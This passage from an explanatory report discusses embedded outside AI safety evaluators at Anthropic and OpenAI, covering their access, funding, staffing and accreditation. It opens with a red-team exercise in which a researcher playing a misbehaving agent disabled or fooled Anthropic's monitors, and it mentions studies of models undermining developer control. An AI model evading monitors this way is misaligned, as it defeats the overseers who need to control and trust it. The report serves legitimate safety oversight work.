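Some direct evidence supports the second reason. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. An outsider who could only send prompts to a finished model could not have run this test.

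In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic has done more to keep its pledge. In October, it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what was removed.

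Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights so far. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The work with Faculty is also at an early stage. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and the two companies didn't mention this possible conflict of interest in their press releases.

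OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the AI company Goodfire as the first assessors. The terms differ for each of them:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, studied by six people over four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
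| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, over six weeks | Can't publish results for models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any further requests for access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack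 messages. Apollo's team also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also plans a second, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the pilots as useful work by credible groups, but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which it considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

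By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may therefore be unable to reach a firm conclusion. Transluce's six weeks were only due to begin around that time. On the evidence so far, Anthropic has kept the central part of its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI has not yet given anyone the access that Altman promised.

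Even with full access, evaluators are limited by time and staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer, because reading internal documents would take up most of their time. Reading speeds support his argument. At 250 words a minute for eight hours, six people can read about 960,000 tokens a day, less than the record of one 50-million-token run, so they have to rely on models for most of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did. If METR placed six people at each of 15 developers, it would need 90 people, more than three times its technical staff.

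People who share an office with a company's staff may also become less willing to criticise it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

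### Who should pay for the tests

Free tokens from a developer let small organisations run tests they couldn't otherwise afford. Tokens are also less of a temptation than cash, because an evaluator can't use them to pay salaries. For its pilot, Transluce accepts computing, equipment and desk space from OpenAI but no payment.

The arrangement still makes evaluators dependent on developers. METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models and getting free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. A developer could reduce the problem by setting the allowance and rate limit in writing before testing starts, so that an unwelcome early result couldn't lead to a smaller allowance. Outside donors can also pay for tokens, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased model.

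*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies at the time. They compare this to the fees that large American companies pay for financial audits. Ten million dollars would cover the tokens for the 600-run suite about 280 times, so most of the money could go to staff.

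The main argument for the fund is that no assessor would depend on the company it assesses. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. A common fund would also give assessors a steadier income than donations and let them hire people for several years.

The fund would still depend on the industry. Koivula and Tlaie want it to start within the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, but with an independent nonprofit managing the money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would need a law. Neither arrangement guarantees access, so a well-funded evaluator could still be limited to four days of testing under a shared rate limit.

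Direct public funding also avoids payments from the companies under assessment, and a government institute can keep a permanent team. However, elections and budget cuts can change the institute's priorities, and without a legal right of access it has to ask developers for their models, as other evaluators do. It seems best to pay salaries from public money or a compulsory levy and run the tests on developers' own chips.

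### Testing while the model is still in training

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a misaligned model could now cause harm before its public release, during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal evaluation, supports this view.

Starting earlier would also give evaluators more time to test. An evaluator who had three weeks during training instead of five days before release could complete the 600 runs at 1 million tokens a minute. The longer period would also leave time for repairs and retests, which don't fit into a few days.

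However, the total computation would rise because evaluators would test several versions of each model. Running the full suite on ten versions would cost $360,000. Further training can change a model's behaviour, so the last version still needs its own test. Evaluators could limit the extra cost by using short runs on early versions and the full budget only near the end.

Early tests also carry a security risk. An unfinished model may have fewer safeguards, and giving more outsiders access creates more ways for it to leak. Chan thinks earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to securely contain a model much smarter than its builders.

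METR has tried to separate its assessments from release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company rather than a single model and plans to repeat the exercise periodically. Launch dates did not determine how long the work could take, but the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

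### Accredited auditors

California's planned approval of verification organisations is one form of accreditation. Koivula and Tlaie want recognised bodies to accredit assessors against common standards for methods, evidence and impartiality. A company, court or insurer could then tell a serious audit from a superficial one without repeating the work. Koivula and Tlaie also hope insurers will charge companies with credible audits less, which would give developers a financial reason to allow thorough testing.

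A certificate is only useful if the standards behind it are good, and the field has no agreed methods yet. An early standard might reward firms that produce tidy documents over those that find problems. Strict rules on independence could exclude the people who know most. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that experts' careers have probably crossed with those of the people they assess. Koivula and Tlaie propose requiring assessors to move to another company after a set period, but there are only a few dozen organisations, so a developer might struggle to find a replacement who knows its systems.

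Accreditation would do more to increase capacity if it also set conditions for developers. A regulator could refuse to recognise an audit unless the auditor had at least 20 working days and a rate limit high enough to complete its test plan. In the worked example, the limit would have to be at least 1.04 million tokens a minute to finish all 600 runs in 20 working days without running tests at weekends.
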